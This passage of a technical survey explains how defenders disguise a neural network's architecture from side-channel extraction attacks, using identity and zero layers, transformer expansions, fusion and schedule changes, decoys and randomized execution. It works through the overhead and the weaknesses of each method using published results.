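Deepening inserts a layer that passes its input through unchanged. With $\varphi$ for the activation function and $U$ for the weights of the new layer,

$$\varphi(U * \varphi(W * X)) = \varphi(W * X).$$

For a fully connected layer, $U$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a convolution with a $k \times k$ kernel, it is

$$U_{a,b,c,d} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = b = \frac{k+1}{2} \text{ and } c = d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

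where $a$ and $b$ give the position inside the kernel, counted from 1, and $c$ and $d$ are the input and output channels. Each output channel takes the center value of the matching input channel and ignores everything else. The kernel width has to be odd, because an even kernel has no center.

The formula printed in *NeurObfuscator* swaps the 0 and the 1. With a 1×1 kernel and 128 channels, it would replace every channel with the sum of the other 127. Ahmadi and colleagues print the correct version.

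Deepening in this form works only if applying the activation function a second time changes nothing, because the network applies it twice. ReLU meets this condition because it turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all other numbers unchanged. GELU, an activation common in language models, multiplies each number $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. It turns 1 into 0.841, and a second application turns 0.841 into 0.673, so the inserted layer would change the network's output. The sigmoid fails too, as Chen and colleagues noted, and *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) repeats the restriction.

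The defender can avoid the problem by inserting the new layer before the activation:

$$\varphi(U * (W * X)) = \varphi(W * X).$$

The network now applies $\varphi$ only once, so this holds for any activation, including GELU. The rewrite leaves two convolutions with nothing between them, a pattern to which DeepSniffer's predictor has learned to assign a low probability. This clue is weaker when the compiler merges each activation into the preceding convolution, because the activation then has no entry of its own in the trace.

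Batch normalization needs a similar adjustment. Li and colleagues place the new layer before it. *ObfuNAS* gives the inserted layer its own batch normalization and chooses the settings to cancel out. At run time, batch normalization turns $x$ into

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are a stored mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift. Setting $\gamma = \sqrt{v + \epsilon}$ and $\beta = \mu$ gives $y = x$. Chen and colleagues had to run training data through the network to estimate the mean and variance, because they wanted to train it further. A defender who only wants to run the network can choose any values for them.

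Layer skipping puts an all-zero layer on a side path and adds its output back:

$$X + U * X = X, \qquad U = 0.$$

Ahmadi and colleagues describe a version of skipping that also applies the activation function on the side path. It requires an activation that maps 0 to 0, which allows ReLU and GELU but rules out the sigmoid. Any bias on the side path must also be zero. Unlike deepening, skipping never applies the activation to the main path a second time, so it suits networks that use GELU.

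Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle more broadly. They allow any operation with zero weights on the side path, as long as its output has the right size, and they also add plain shortcuts multiplied by zero. They also replace existing operations with convolutions. An identity convolution can replace a skip connection, which carries a map past one or more layers, and a convolution whose weights are all $1/k^2$ can replace average pooling over $k \times k$ patches. With several channels, the replacement for average pooling is exact only if the weights between different channels are zero. Max pooling has no such replacement, because taking a maximum is not a weighted sum.

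### Larger kernels and added zeros

Kernel widening surrounds each kernel with zeros. To go from width $k$ to width $k'$, let $\delta = (k' - k)/2$ be the width of the border. Then

$$U_{p,q} = \begin{cases} W_{p-\delta,\,q-\delta} & \text{if } \delta < p \le \delta + k \text{ and } \delta < q \le \delta + k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula in *ObfuNAS* omits the shift by $\delta$. The zeros added to the kernel contribute nothing to the sum. The input map also needs $\delta$ more zeros on every side to keep the kernel centered on the same positions. If the two kernel widths differ by an odd number, $\delta$ is not a whole number and the border cannot be the same width on every side.

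Widening the kernel to 5×5 increases the running example from 73,728 to 204,800 weights, while its feature maps stay the same size. Someone who counts addresses would correctly conclude that the executed layer has 5×5 kernels. The proportional increase is largest for 1×1 kernels, which have nine times as many weights after widening to 3×3.

Dummy addition creates an array of zeros with the same shape as a layer's output and adds it to the output one or more times. The compiler usually merges these additions into the preceding layer, which then appears to read more data than its size would explain. In the running example, each addition can make the layer read up to 1,605,632 extra values. If the additions run separately instead, the original layer keeps its ordinary trace and an attacker sees a plain addition after it.

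### Latency on single layers

Li and colleagues measured the added latency of the sequence rewrites on single convolutions of various sizes, using Nvidia GPUs.

| Rewrite | Added operators | Added latency |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise branching into two | 1 convolution, 1 join | 21–27% |
| Output-wise branching into four | 3 convolutions, 1 join | 38–49% |
| Deepening with a 1×1 kernel | 1 convolution | 39–89% |
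| Skipping | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

Branching adds about 10 to 14% to a layer's running time per added operator, far less than deepening or skipping, because the pieces together do no more multiplications than the original layer. A defender who wants a high layer error rate can therefore make more edits for the same added time by branching. The overhead for the whole network is much lower because the defender rewrites only some layers.

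In the running example, a 1×1 identity layer would need 206 million multiplications, 22% as many as the original layer, but it would move more data, about 3.2 million values compared with 2.5 million. A 3×3 zero layer would need twice as many multiplications as the original. A defender could reduce that number by using a 1×1 kernel, since any all-zero kernel gives the same output.

To test the rewrites that disguise a layer's size, Li and colleagues used a convolution with 64 input channels and 128 output channels, along with the layer before it, which turned a three-channel image into 64 channels. They report the dimension error rate (DER), which was 0 for the undefended layer. The last column of the table, calculated from the definition of DER, gives the DER of an attacker who reads the rewritten layer's channel counts exactly.

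| Change to the preceding layer | Added latency | Measured DER | DER of an exact reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output channels widened by 1.25 | 4% | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| Kernel widened from 3×3 to 5×5 | 5% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Two dummy additions | 4% | 0.42 | 0 |

Most of the measured error therefore comes from misreading the trace, which retraining could correct. The score for the widened layer would then fall from 1.20 to about 0.25. Kernel widening and dummy addition don't change the channel counts, so their effect on this score could disappear.

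Those were also the favorable cases, as most other kernel changes added too much latency to be practical. Dummy additions had no effect when Li and colleagues applied them to the 64-to-128-channel layer itself, because the GPU ran that convolution as more than one program and the compiler could not merge the additions into the first one.

### Whether a compiler would undo the rewrite

Compilers remove unnecessary work, so they may remove an added identity layer or layer of zeros, which is unnecessary by design. Li and colleagues compiled their networks with TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, and named three of its optimizations. Constant folding computes in advance any expression that contains only constants. Common-subexpression elimination computes a repeated expression once and shares the result. Operator fusion merges successive operations into one program.

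None of these optimizations should remove an identity or zero convolution. Its weights are constants, but its input changes with every image, so the compiler cannot compute the result in advance. The two halves of a branched layer have different weights, so they are not repeated expressions. The added convolutions increased latency by 39 to 130%, which would be very unlikely if the compiler had deleted them. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether other optimizations would remove them.

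A compiler could remove the added layers if it inspected the weights. Recognizing an identity kernel takes one pass over its values, and the addition of an array of zeros is even easier to spot. A compiler that merges parallel convolutions with the same input would undo output-wise branching without looking at the weights. Zero layers are slightly harder to remove because zero times infinity is not zero in floating-point arithmetic, so a compiler that follows the rules strictly cannot assume that the output is zero. The defender usually controls the compiler and can switch off an optimization, but should check the compiled program, because a rewrite that the compiler has removed offers no protection.

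Hardware can also expose a rewrite. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero or compress zeros before sending them to memory, so a zero layer would finish unusually fast. An identity layer writes an exact copy of the map it reads, which an observer could notice if the data were unencrypted.

Nonzero weights avoid most of these problems. For a deepening layer with ReLU, the defender could shuffle the channels and multiply each by a different positive number. ReLU gives the same result whether this happens before or after it, so the next layer can reverse the shuffle and the scaling in its weights. The inserted layer then no longer copies its input exactly, so a compiler that looks for identity kernels would not find one. If there is no activation between the inserted 1×1 layer and the layer before it, the inserted layer can multiply the channels by any invertible matrix, as long as the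 layer before it includes the inverse.

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, developed nonzero versions of widening that let someone who has stolen a network defeat its watermark, a hidden message in its internals that the owner could use to prove the theft. In one construction, several new neurons have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero, so their contributions cancel. In another, several neurons replace an existing one and their outgoing weights add up to the original's, which generalizes the equal division in *Net2Net*. They then rescaled the weights and shuffled the neurons to make the additions hard to find. In most of their tests on nine watermarking schemes, adding fewer than 5% extra neurons made the watermark unreadable. Compared with plain copies, these constructions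 give more protection against a compiler or a person who inspects the weights, but they hide no more from a trace, because an observer of memory traffic sees only how many neurons there are.

Some schemes add layers only to the stored model. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) inserts dummy nodes into the file of a network for phones and other small devices, and the real layers do not use the dummies' outputs. This can confuse someone who opens the file, but an attacker with a memory trace could filter out the dummy layers because nothing reads what they write. This filter would not remove a skipping layer, because the chip has to read its output to add it back.

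### Transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of $h$ numbers. It consists of many similar blocks, each with two parts. The attention part combines information from different tokens through several parallel units called heads. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) expands each token's list to $p$ numbers, applies an activation function and reduces the list back to $h$ numbers. The block adds the output of each part to that part's input.

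Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, give six ways to enlarge a transformer and prove that each preserves its function. Like *Net2Net*, they were meant for training. The simplest widens the MLP. Let $X$ hold the tokens' lists, one per row, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the two weight matrices of the MLP. The expansion adds new columns $M$ to the first matrix and rows of zeros to the second:

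$$\varphi\big(X\,[\,W_1\ \ M\,]\big)\begin{bmatrix} W_2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = \varphi(XW_1)\,W_2 + \varphi(XM)\cdot 0 = \varphi(XW_1)\,W_2.$$

The columns in $M$ and the biases can have any values, because the zeros cancel their output. This holds for GELU as well as ReLU. A new attention head can be added in the same way, with zeros in the part of the output matrix that multiplies the head's output.

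Adding a whole block is the transformer's version of layer skipping. If the last matrices of the attention and MLP parts and the last bias of the MLP are all zero, both parts output zero and the block passes its input on unchanged. Every block already has a skip connection and an addition, so the added block has the same sequence of operations as a real one. The defender can insert it at any depth without an identity matrix or a repeated activation.

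Two of the expansions need a correction factor. Attention compares tokens using lists of $k$ numbers called queries and keys, and divides the results by $\sqrt{k}$. If the defender lengthens the lists to $\hat{k}$ and fills the new part of the keys with zeros, attention divides by $\sqrt{\hat{k}}$ instead, which makes the results too small. Multiplying the original key weights by $\sqrt{\hat{k}/k}$ corrects this.

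Expanding $h$ affects normalization. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides each number in a token's list by the list's root mean square and then multiplies it by a learned scale. Adding zeros to the list lowers the mean square from $S/h$ to $S/\hat{h}$, where $S$ is the sum of the squares. The normalized numbers are then too large by a factor of $\sqrt{\hat{h}/h}$, so the defender multiplies the learned scales by $\sqrt{h/\hat{h}}$. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean, which would turn the added zeros into other numbers. Gesmundo and Maile note that some earlier expansions were only nearly function-preserving because of LayerNorm. The defender must also expand $h$ in every block at once, since the blocks add their outputs to the same list.

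The defender can branch an MLP by dividing the columns of $W_1$ and the matching rows of $W_2$ into two groups, running each group as a smaller MLP and adding the outputs. The result is the same because the activation function treats each number separately.

### Weight traffic during text generation

The overhead differs from that in the convolutional example, where the maps take up about thirty times as much memory as the weights. A chip that generates text for one user produces one token at a time, and for each token it reads essentially every weight from memory but uses each for only one multiplication. Memory speed therefore limits the model's speed, and every added weight takes extra time.

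In a model with 32 blocks, $h$ = 4,096, $p$ = 16,384 and 32 heads of 128 numbers each, the attention part of a block has four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, or 67.1 million weights. The MLP has two 4,096 × 16,384 matrices, or 134.2 million weights. At two bytes per weight, each block reads 403 megabytes of weights per token. Widening the MLP by a factor of 1.25 adds 33.6 million weights, or 67 megabytes, which increases the amount read per block by one-sixth.

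Across all 32 blocks, the traffic rises from 12.9 to 15.0 gigabytes per token. If the memory delivers 2 terabytes per second, the minimum time per token rises from 6.4 to 7.5 milliseconds. The following table gives the same calculation for other rewrites. The calculation leaves out the input and output embeddings and the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens, which would also grow with some of these rewrites.

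| Rewrite | Added weight traffic per token |
|---|---|
| MLPs split into two halves | 0% |
| One extra head in every block | 1.0% |
| One extra block | 3.1% |
| Queries and keys lengthened by 1.25 | 4.2% |
| MLPs widened by 1.25 | 16.7% |
| $h$ expanded by 1.25 | 25% |

Splitting adds no weights, and the extra lists it moves contain only a few thousand numbers per token, so it should add little overhead beyond the time to start more programs. Widening can't avoid the overhead of its extra reads, because those reads mislead the attacker. The defender could save storage by reading the same copied columns twice, but this would not reduce traffic, and an observer who sees addresses would notice the repeats.

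Widening adds about the same relative overhead when the chip serves many users at once. The chip can then read each weight once and use it for several tokens, so arithmetic may become the limit instead of reading weights. But the wider matrices also need one-sixth more multiplications.

The regular structure of a transformer also limits what a small change can hide. If the defender widens only one of 32 MLPs, the trace contains 31 identical blocks and one exception, so an attacker can guess the original size from the others. Widening all of them equally removes that clue but incurs the full 16.7% overhead. Adding a block of the standard size is less conspicuous but changes the apparent depth by only one.

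Nobody appears to have published an attack on the memory trace of a transformer rewritten in these ways. *Energon* (2025) shows that a transformer's structure can leak through a GPU's power draw and temperature. It uses them to predict the number of attention heads and then the number of layers, and reports up to 100% accuracy on the test samples for pretrained language models from the T5 family and from Meta. Its classifier chooses among known configurations, so an extra head or block might produce a combination it wasn't trained on, but nobody has tested whether that would hide the original model.

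Research on language models often uses the word "obfuscation" for something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses "architectural obfuscation" for methods that shuffle a model's internal values or transform the numbers that represent its tokens. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies defenses that disguise weights before an untrusted GPU multiplies by them. These defenses shuffle or rescale a matrix's columns, or add a mask that a protected part of the device later removes. The matrix keeps its shape, so the GPU reads as many weights as before and the trace still shows the model's dimensions.

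They also assume that the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one and that the attacker can identify the public model with standard fingerprinting techniques. If so, the attacker can look up the structure without recording a trace, so rewriting the network would protect very little. The rewrites are more useful for a transformer whose design has never been published.

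## Changing fusion and scheduling

Function-preserving rewrites change the layers that the chip runs. A defender can also keep the layers the same and change how a compiler turns them into programs for the chip. The network then does the same arithmetic, but its trace shows a different number of programs, or programs with different running times and memory traffic.

### Why compiled networks leave regular traces

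Developers usually describe a network in a Python framework such as PyTorch. TVM, the compiler that Li and colleagues used, converts this description into a graph of operations and simplifies the graph. With fusion, the GPU runs a convolution, a batch normalization and a ReLU as one program instead of three.

TVM then needs a schedule for each program. The chip works through a layer in blocks that fit in its fast memory, and the block size affects how often it reads the same data. In the 64-to-128-channel layer from the earlier sections, a chip that computes 64 output channels at a time goes through the input map twice, which takes about 1.6 million reads. If it computes 32 at a time, it goes through the map four times and makes 3.2 million reads. TVM's tuner, AutoTVM, tries schedules on the actual chip and uses a machine-learning model to predict which others might be fast.

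A search like this probably won't obfuscate the trace by itself, because the tuner looks for the fastest schedule and tends to find the same one each time for a given layer on a given GPU. Li and colleagues tested this by tuning one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials. All three searches returned the same schedule, and the clock cycles, memory reads and cache use were nearly identical.

This regularity helps an attacker, who can compile candidate layers with the same software on the same model of GPU and expect traces like the victim's. But the test covered only one layer and one tuner. Layers with several schedules that are almost equally fast may vary more.

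### Selective fusion

Selective fusion limits how many operations the compiler may merge into a layer. If the limit is zero, the convolution, batch normalization and ReLU run separately, and the trace has three entries instead of one. Li and colleagues measured 14 to 15% more latency on a single convolution, or about 7% per added entry, compared with 10 to 14% for branching.

The extra time comes from starting more programs and moving intermediate results through memory. In the running example, the fused layer moves about 2.5 million values. Running the other two operations separately adds 6.4 million, because each reads and writes the full output map. Caches may absorb some of this traffic.

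An attacker who reads the longer trace correctly still recovers the right structure, and in more detail, because the batch normalization and the ReLU are part of the original network. Selective fusion therefore works only if the attacker misreads the trace. The predictors that Li and colleagues tested were likely to misread it, because they had labels for convolutions, linear layers, max pooling and softmax (the step that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities), but none for a separate ReLU. An attacker who trained on unfused networks could add that label. DeepSniffer relies on separate ReLU layers for its size estimates.

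Fusing more operations can also hide information. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* reports that earlier attacks fail on networks with fused operators, and proposes a two-phase attack that recovers their layers. But fusion offers little protection against an attacker who expects it. Li and colleagues trained predictors on networks with ordinary fusion, and these made almost no mistakes when given cache counters.

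Ordinary fusion merges only simple steps, such as scaling and addition, into a neighboring layer. A chip that fused whole convolutional layers and kept the feature maps between them in on-chip memory would hide more, because the read-after-write dependencies between those layers would not be visible on the memory bus.

### Schedule modification

AutoTVM could produce varied schedules if the defender changed the set it searches, but each change would require another slow search. Li and colleagues instead edit the schedule the tuner has already found. They set one number in each group of block sizes to 1 and adjust the other two to keep the product the same. In their example, the block sizes are [4, 8, 4] in one direction and [2, 4, 2] in the other. Setting the first number in each group to 1 gives [1, 8, 16] and [1, 4, 4]. The products are still 128 and 16, so each block still covers 2,048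 results.

This edit noticeably changed latency and cache use without slowing the layer much. A second edit of the same kind greatly increased both clock cycles and off-chip memory reads.

Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from how TVM's standard GPU templates use these numbers. The middle number in each group sets how many threads, or parallel workers, share a block. The other two set how many results each thread computes.

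| Block sizes | Threads per block | Results per thread |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 8, 4] and [2, 4, 2] | 8 × 4 = 32 | 16 × 4 = 64 |
| [1, 8, 16] and [1, 4, 4] | 8 × 4 = 32 | 16 × 4 = 64 |
| Middle number set to 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 128 × 16 = 2,048 |

The first edit changes only which results each thread computes. If the second edit sets the middle number to 1, a single thread has to compute the whole block. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, so 31 places in the group would stay empty. A thread can keep at most 255 values in its registers, the fastest memory on the chip, so the chip would have to store most of the 2,048 running sums elsewhere, often in off-chip memory, and read them back repeatedly.

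Li and colleagues also tried 100 random schedules on the 64-to-128-channel layer, varying 13 settings across two convolution methods. The DER rose above 1 in trials 7, 23 and 25, sometimes with only about 1% more latency. They concluded that changing the schedule disguised a layer's size far better than any other single change.

Those were the best of 100 attempts, though. As with kernel widening, the channel counts did not change, so training on modified schedules would probably reduce the error. The error might not fall to zero, because a small layer with an inefficient schedule can produce the same counter values as a larger layer with an efficient one.

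A new schedule does not affect the address-counting attack. It changes the order of the reads and how often the chip repeats them, but the chip still has to read every weight and input value at least once. Shrivastava and Sarangi make the related objection that shuffling the order of the blocks does not change the number of accesses or the average distance between a write and the later read.

### NNReArch

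In *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) also used schedules to hide a network's structure, but from an attacker who measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They ran VTA, an open-source accelerator design, on the reprogrammable chip of a PYNQ-Z1 board. They recorded the chip's emissions with a probe and averaged 50 measurements taken with the same input to reduce noise.

The emissions from a convolutional layer alternate between bursts of arithmetic and quieter stalls, when the chip waits for data. Each burst consists of several spikes of about equal width. With $M$ bursts, $N$ spikes per burst, spike width $w$ and stall length $S$, the layer takes

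$$T = M(Nw + S).$$

The schedule affects all four numbers. For example, the chip handles 16 input channels at once, so a layer with 256 input channels has 16 spikes per burst. If the schedule divides the input channels into two blocks, $N$ falls to 8.

To disguise a layer, the defender looks for another layer with the same amount of arithmetic, chooses a schedule that gives the same number of bursts, and lengthens the stalls to match. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on a 3×3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 14×14 map. This layer takes the chip 451,584 arithmetic steps, the same number as a convolution from 128 to 128 channels on a 28×28 map. With suitable schedules, both layers have four bursts. Adding about 0.35 milliseconds to each of the first layer's four stalls makes it resemble the second. This adds 1.4 milliseconds in total to a layer whose arithmetic takes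 at least 4.5 milliseconds.

They call the resulting traces indistinguishable, but by their formula the first layer has 16 spikes per burst and the second has 8, so an attacker could still tell them apart if the spikes remained countable.

#### Results on VGG-19

AutoTVM often gives similar layers the same schedule, so an attacker who has solved one layer can try the same settings on the next. The tool's balance mode gives repeated layers different schedules, chosen from the faster ones. On VGG-19, the total time for the convolutional layers rose by 3.06%, from 1,670 to 1,721 milliseconds. By the paper's count, the number of candidates an attacker has to check rose from 62,559 to 169,712, a factor of 2.7.

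Both totals are small for a computer because the attacker solves one layer at a time, so the candidates for each layer add up instead of multiplying. At a full second per comparison, the search would take 47 hours instead of 17.

The count also assumes that when the previous layer's settings fail, the attacker must consider every possible layer with every possible schedule. An attacker who knew the defense would first try the previous layer's dimensions with every schedule. Under the paper's counting rules, that would reduce the total to about 98,000, 1.6 times the undefended number.

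In secure mode, the tool also disguises some layers as others. With 8 of the 16 convolutional layers disguised, VGG-19's convolutions took 1,928 milliseconds, an increase of 15.42%. Luo and colleagues expect this to enlarge the attacker's search massively, but they don't say by how much and didn't run an extraction attack on the defended network. Two of the eight imitated layers have an output map twice as wide as the input map. A classifier's ordinary convolutions can't widen a map, and the attacker Luo and colleagues describe considers only outputs no wider than the input.

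The disguises would probably fail against a memory trace. The number of multiplications in a convolution equals the number of weights times the number of positions in the output map, so a disguise that keeps the number of multiplications but changes the map's width implies a different number of weights. In the example above, the imitated layer has 147,456 weights, but an observer who counts addresses would find the real layer's 589,824.

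### Decoys and unraveled paths

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) defends against an attacker who runs a program on the same computer as the network. The attacker repeatedly removes parts of the machine-learning library's code from the shared cache and times how long they take to reload. A fast reload shows that the network has just run that code. On a laptop processor, this method counted the 173 operations it tracked in ResNet-50 with an average error of 2.9.

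The first defense trains a tiny decoy network at the same time as the real one. The attacker can see that a function was called but not which program called it, so the attacker's counts include both networks. The error in the table is the sum of the differences between these counts and the true ones.

| Decoy | Convolutions counted (true: 53) | ReLUs counted (true: 49) | Total error | Time per run |
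|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 48.9 | 2.9 | 17.88 s |
| 1 convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 1,282 | 23.79 s |
| 1 convolution, 1 ReLU | 360.0 | 394.0 | 1,612 | 23.85 s |
| 2 convolutions, 2 ReLUs, 1 addition | 414.6 | 715.1 | 2,211 | 26.26 s |

The overhead is 33 to 47%, far more than for the compiler changes. The total error can also exaggerate the protection. For example, the smallest decoy produced 1,282 errors but left the ReLU count nearly correct. That count was among the most informative features when Hong and colleagues trained classifiers to identify 13 standard networks.

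A decoy hides less from an attacker who sees addresses. The decoy and the main network never use each other's feature maps, so the attacker could follow the read-after-write dependencies to separate the trace into two unrelated networks. A decoy should work better against an attacker who sees only the combined memory traffic or shared cache counters.

The second defense computes parts of a ResNet several times. Each block adds its output to its input, so two successive blocks compute

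$$y_1 = x + f_1(x), \qquad y_2 = y_1 + f_2(y_1).$$

The second formula uses $y_1$ twice. The defender can compute $y_1$ separately for each use, which runs the first block twice without changing the result. Unraveling three blocks in this way takes seven block computations: four of the first, two of the second and one of the third.

Hong and colleagues unraveled the first 3 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. The attacker's error rose to about 28, and the running time rose 34% to 24.03 seconds. They describe the benefit as marginal. Each further block doubles the work, so unraveling all 16 together would take 65,535 block computations.

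Unraveling should affect a memory trace too, since the network uses every extra result. But the copies of a block use the same weights, so an attacker who sees addresses would notice the chip reading those weights four times, unless the defender stored four copies of them.

### Schedules that change with every run

Selective fusion, schedule modification and NNReArch all set the program when the owner compiles the network, and every run then repeats it. This avoids switching while the network runs, but an attacker can record many runs and average away the measurement noise. Changing the schedule for each run makes this averaging harder.

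Hong and colleagues describe choosing among the unraveled paths at random in each run. But their appendix lists only one order, so they probably measured a fixed program.

A defender could also compile several versions of each layer and pick one at random. Four versions of each of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers would need 64 programs but allow about 4.3 billion combinations. The versions could share one set of weights if they used the same storage layout, so switching would add little work beyond starting a different program. The main overhead would come from using schedules other than the fastest, but the 3% increase in NNReArch's balance mode suggests that this overhead could be modest.

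The protection is weaker than it looks from the 4.3 billion combinations, because an attacker who works layer by layer faces only four versions at a time. Variation could even help the attacker, because two different layers may look alike under one schedule, but the right candidate has to match the trace under all four. Nobody appears to have built such a defense and measured it against an attack on a network's structure.

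Researchers have tested randomized execution order mainly to protect weights. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) proposed shuffling the multiplications within a layer for every classification, and noted that the layers must still run in sequence. This shuffling therefore leaves the number and order of the layers visible. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes an accelerator that starts each layer's computations at a random position. *BlackJack* (2023) adds shuffling hardware that handles loops of any length on small devices.

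The random order must also stay secret. In earlier software, an attacker could observe the shuffling algorithm and put the recorded operations back in their original order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) changes the algorithm to prevent this.

Two more designs from 2025 build the shuffling into a small general-purpose processor. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) shuffles individual instructions while the program runs. This slowed a small program that performs multiply-and-add, the basic operation of a neural network, by 13.7%. The paper also shows that inserting random dummy instructions is not enough on its own, because an attacker can select recordings of similar length, many of which line up.

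*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) instead shuffles the order of a loop's iterations. The processor starts at a random position and works through the loop in groups of four or eight iterations, in random order within each group. Memory accesses stay close enough together for the cache to work well, and the loop needs no extra instructions, so Narkthong and Xu call the slowdown negligible. The processor uses 4 to 6% more look-up tables, the basic logic units of the test chip.

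The design was tested with an electromagnetic attack on a loop with 16 secret weights. On the unprotected processor, the attack needed between 22 and about 1,100 recordings per weight. With groups of eight, an attacker who already knew the preceding weights recovered only 4 of the 16 from a million recordings, and a more realistic attacker recovered only the first weight.

Neither processor has been tested against an attack on a network's memory trace. Narkthong and Xu expect their design to help against timing and cache attacks but leave that to future work. Shuffling a loop, like changing the schedule, would not hide a layer's size from an observer who counts addresses.

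*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) randomizes where a GPU stores a large language model's weights, to make them harder to reconstruct from copied memory or intercepted transfers. Its reported speed on LLaMA and Qwen models is near-native. The defense changes the storage layout but not the schedule or the number of weights in each layer, so an attacker who can tell where one layer's reads end and the next layer's begin could still estimate each layer's size.

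## Choosing which changes to make

A defender can apply each rewrite, fusion limit or schedule change to any layer, and nearly all of them add running time. Even a small network has far too many combinations to test. Under the limits Li and colleagues set for NeurObfuscator, a layer has five splitting options: it can stay whole, or be split into two or four parts by either input or output channels. It can also gain a deepening layer, a skipping layer, both or neither. That gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 options per layer, or about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations for an 18-layer network, before counting the fusion settings.

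Defenders use a search program that compares candidates by a score. Published tools have based this score on how wrongly a predictor infers the structure, how poorly the visible structure trains, or how similar the layers look in the trace. The search won't optimize for any kind of protection that the score leaves out.

### Maximizing a predictor's error

NeurObfuscator attacks every candidate network and keeps the ones on which the attack makes the most errors. The owner must first build the attack separately for each model of GPU. Li and colleagues generated 6,000 random networks for 32×32 images and another 6,000 for 224×224 images, mixing ordinary convolutions with blocks from ResNet and from MobileNet, a family of small classifiers for phones. They ran the networks, recorded their traces and labeled each trace with the true layers. They then trained 15 predictors for each image size,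 five for each of the attacker's three views. The predictors were recurrent networks like DeepSniffer's, with 64 to 512 hidden units.

All the training networks were undefended. The predictors therefore had no examples of what the tool's own changes do to a trace.

Let $T^*$ be the original running time, $T$ the candidate's running time, $B$ the latency budget (0.02 for 2%) and $N$ the number of predictors. The search looks for the candidate with the highest score

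$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LER}_i}{\epsilon + \left(\dfrac{T - (1+B)T^*}{T^*}\right)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Li and colleagues state the goal as a limit, $T < (1+B)T^*$, but the formula uses the budget as a target. The squared term grows as a candidate's latency moves away from the budget, whether above or below it. With a budget of 10% and $\epsilon$ = 0.001, a candidate with an LER of 2 and no added latency scores 2/0.011, or about 182. A candidate with an LER of 1 that uses the whole 10% scores 1,000. The search would select the second, although it is slower and protects less by the tool's own measure. Applying the penalty only above the budget would avoid this.

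The search uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by recombining them. It starts with 16 random candidates, each a set of lists with one entry per layer. In each generation, the higher-scoring half of the pool becomes the parents. The program cuts the lists of two parents at a random point and swaps the ends, adds random noise to the entries, and rounds the results to valid options. It then adds the offspring to the pool and drops the candidates with the lowest scores. The scores leveled off after about 20 generations.

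The noise starts with a standard deviation of 8, which the program halves every four generations. At first, the noise flips an on-off entry such as deepening almost half the time, so the early generations are close to random sampling. By the 17th generation, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the chance of a flip is about 16%.

#### Whole networks

Li and colleagues obtained the LER of 2.44 on ResNet-18, or 44 edits, by running a search on an RTX-3090 with a 2% budget. They also ran the search with only one kind of change at a time. Branching and selective fusion did better than deepening and skipping, and all four together did best. Larger budgets brought smaller and smaller gains because the search had already used the changes that add the most error for the least time.

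Forty-four edits are more than a 2% budget should allow. The predictors must have output at least 26 more layers than the original has. In the single-layer tests, each added operator took 10 to 14% of the layer's running time with branching and about 7% with selective fusion. If ResNet-18's layers take roughly equal time, 26 added operators would slow the whole network by 10 to 20%, and a 2% budget would allow only three to five.

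Most of the 44 edits probably come from errors in interpreting the trace, which lead the predictors to output layers that never ran. The search may also have found some layers that can be split with unusually little overhead.

The reported errors also come from the same predictors that guided the search. For the larger images, Li and colleagues used only three predictors, all with cache counters, because those without them already made many mistakes on undefended networks. A search that tries many candidates against three predictors will favor candidates that exploit those predictors' weaknesses. A fairer test would use a predictor that was not used in the search, preferably one trained on obfuscated networks.

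#### Layer sizes

NeurObfuscator runs a separate search to disguise layer sizes, using widening, larger kernels, dummy additions and schedule changes. The predictor in this search is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. Li and colleagues trained it on about 50,000 traces of single convolutions. The search's score uses the DER instead of the LER.

The search was tested on the 64-to-128-channel layer from VGG-19. The table's last column compares how many multiplications the predicted and original layers would need, assuming both have the same kernel and map size.

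| Latency budget | Predicted channels | DER | Multiplications of the predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64→128 | 0.00 | 1.0 times |
| 1% | 177→91 | 2.05 | 2.0 times |
| 2% | 207→93 | 2.51 | 2.3 times |
| 5% | 225→92 | 2.80 | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 176→319 | 3.24 | 6.9 times |
| 20% | 141→413 | 3.43 | 7.1 times |

An attacker could often notice that such a prediction is wrong. A layer with 207 input and 93 output channels would need more than twice as many multiplications as the original, yet the obfuscated layer takes only 2% longer to run. The attacker can build the predicted layer, run it on the same model of GPU and compare its trace with the obfuscated layer's. If the traces don't match, the attacker knows to try other sizes.

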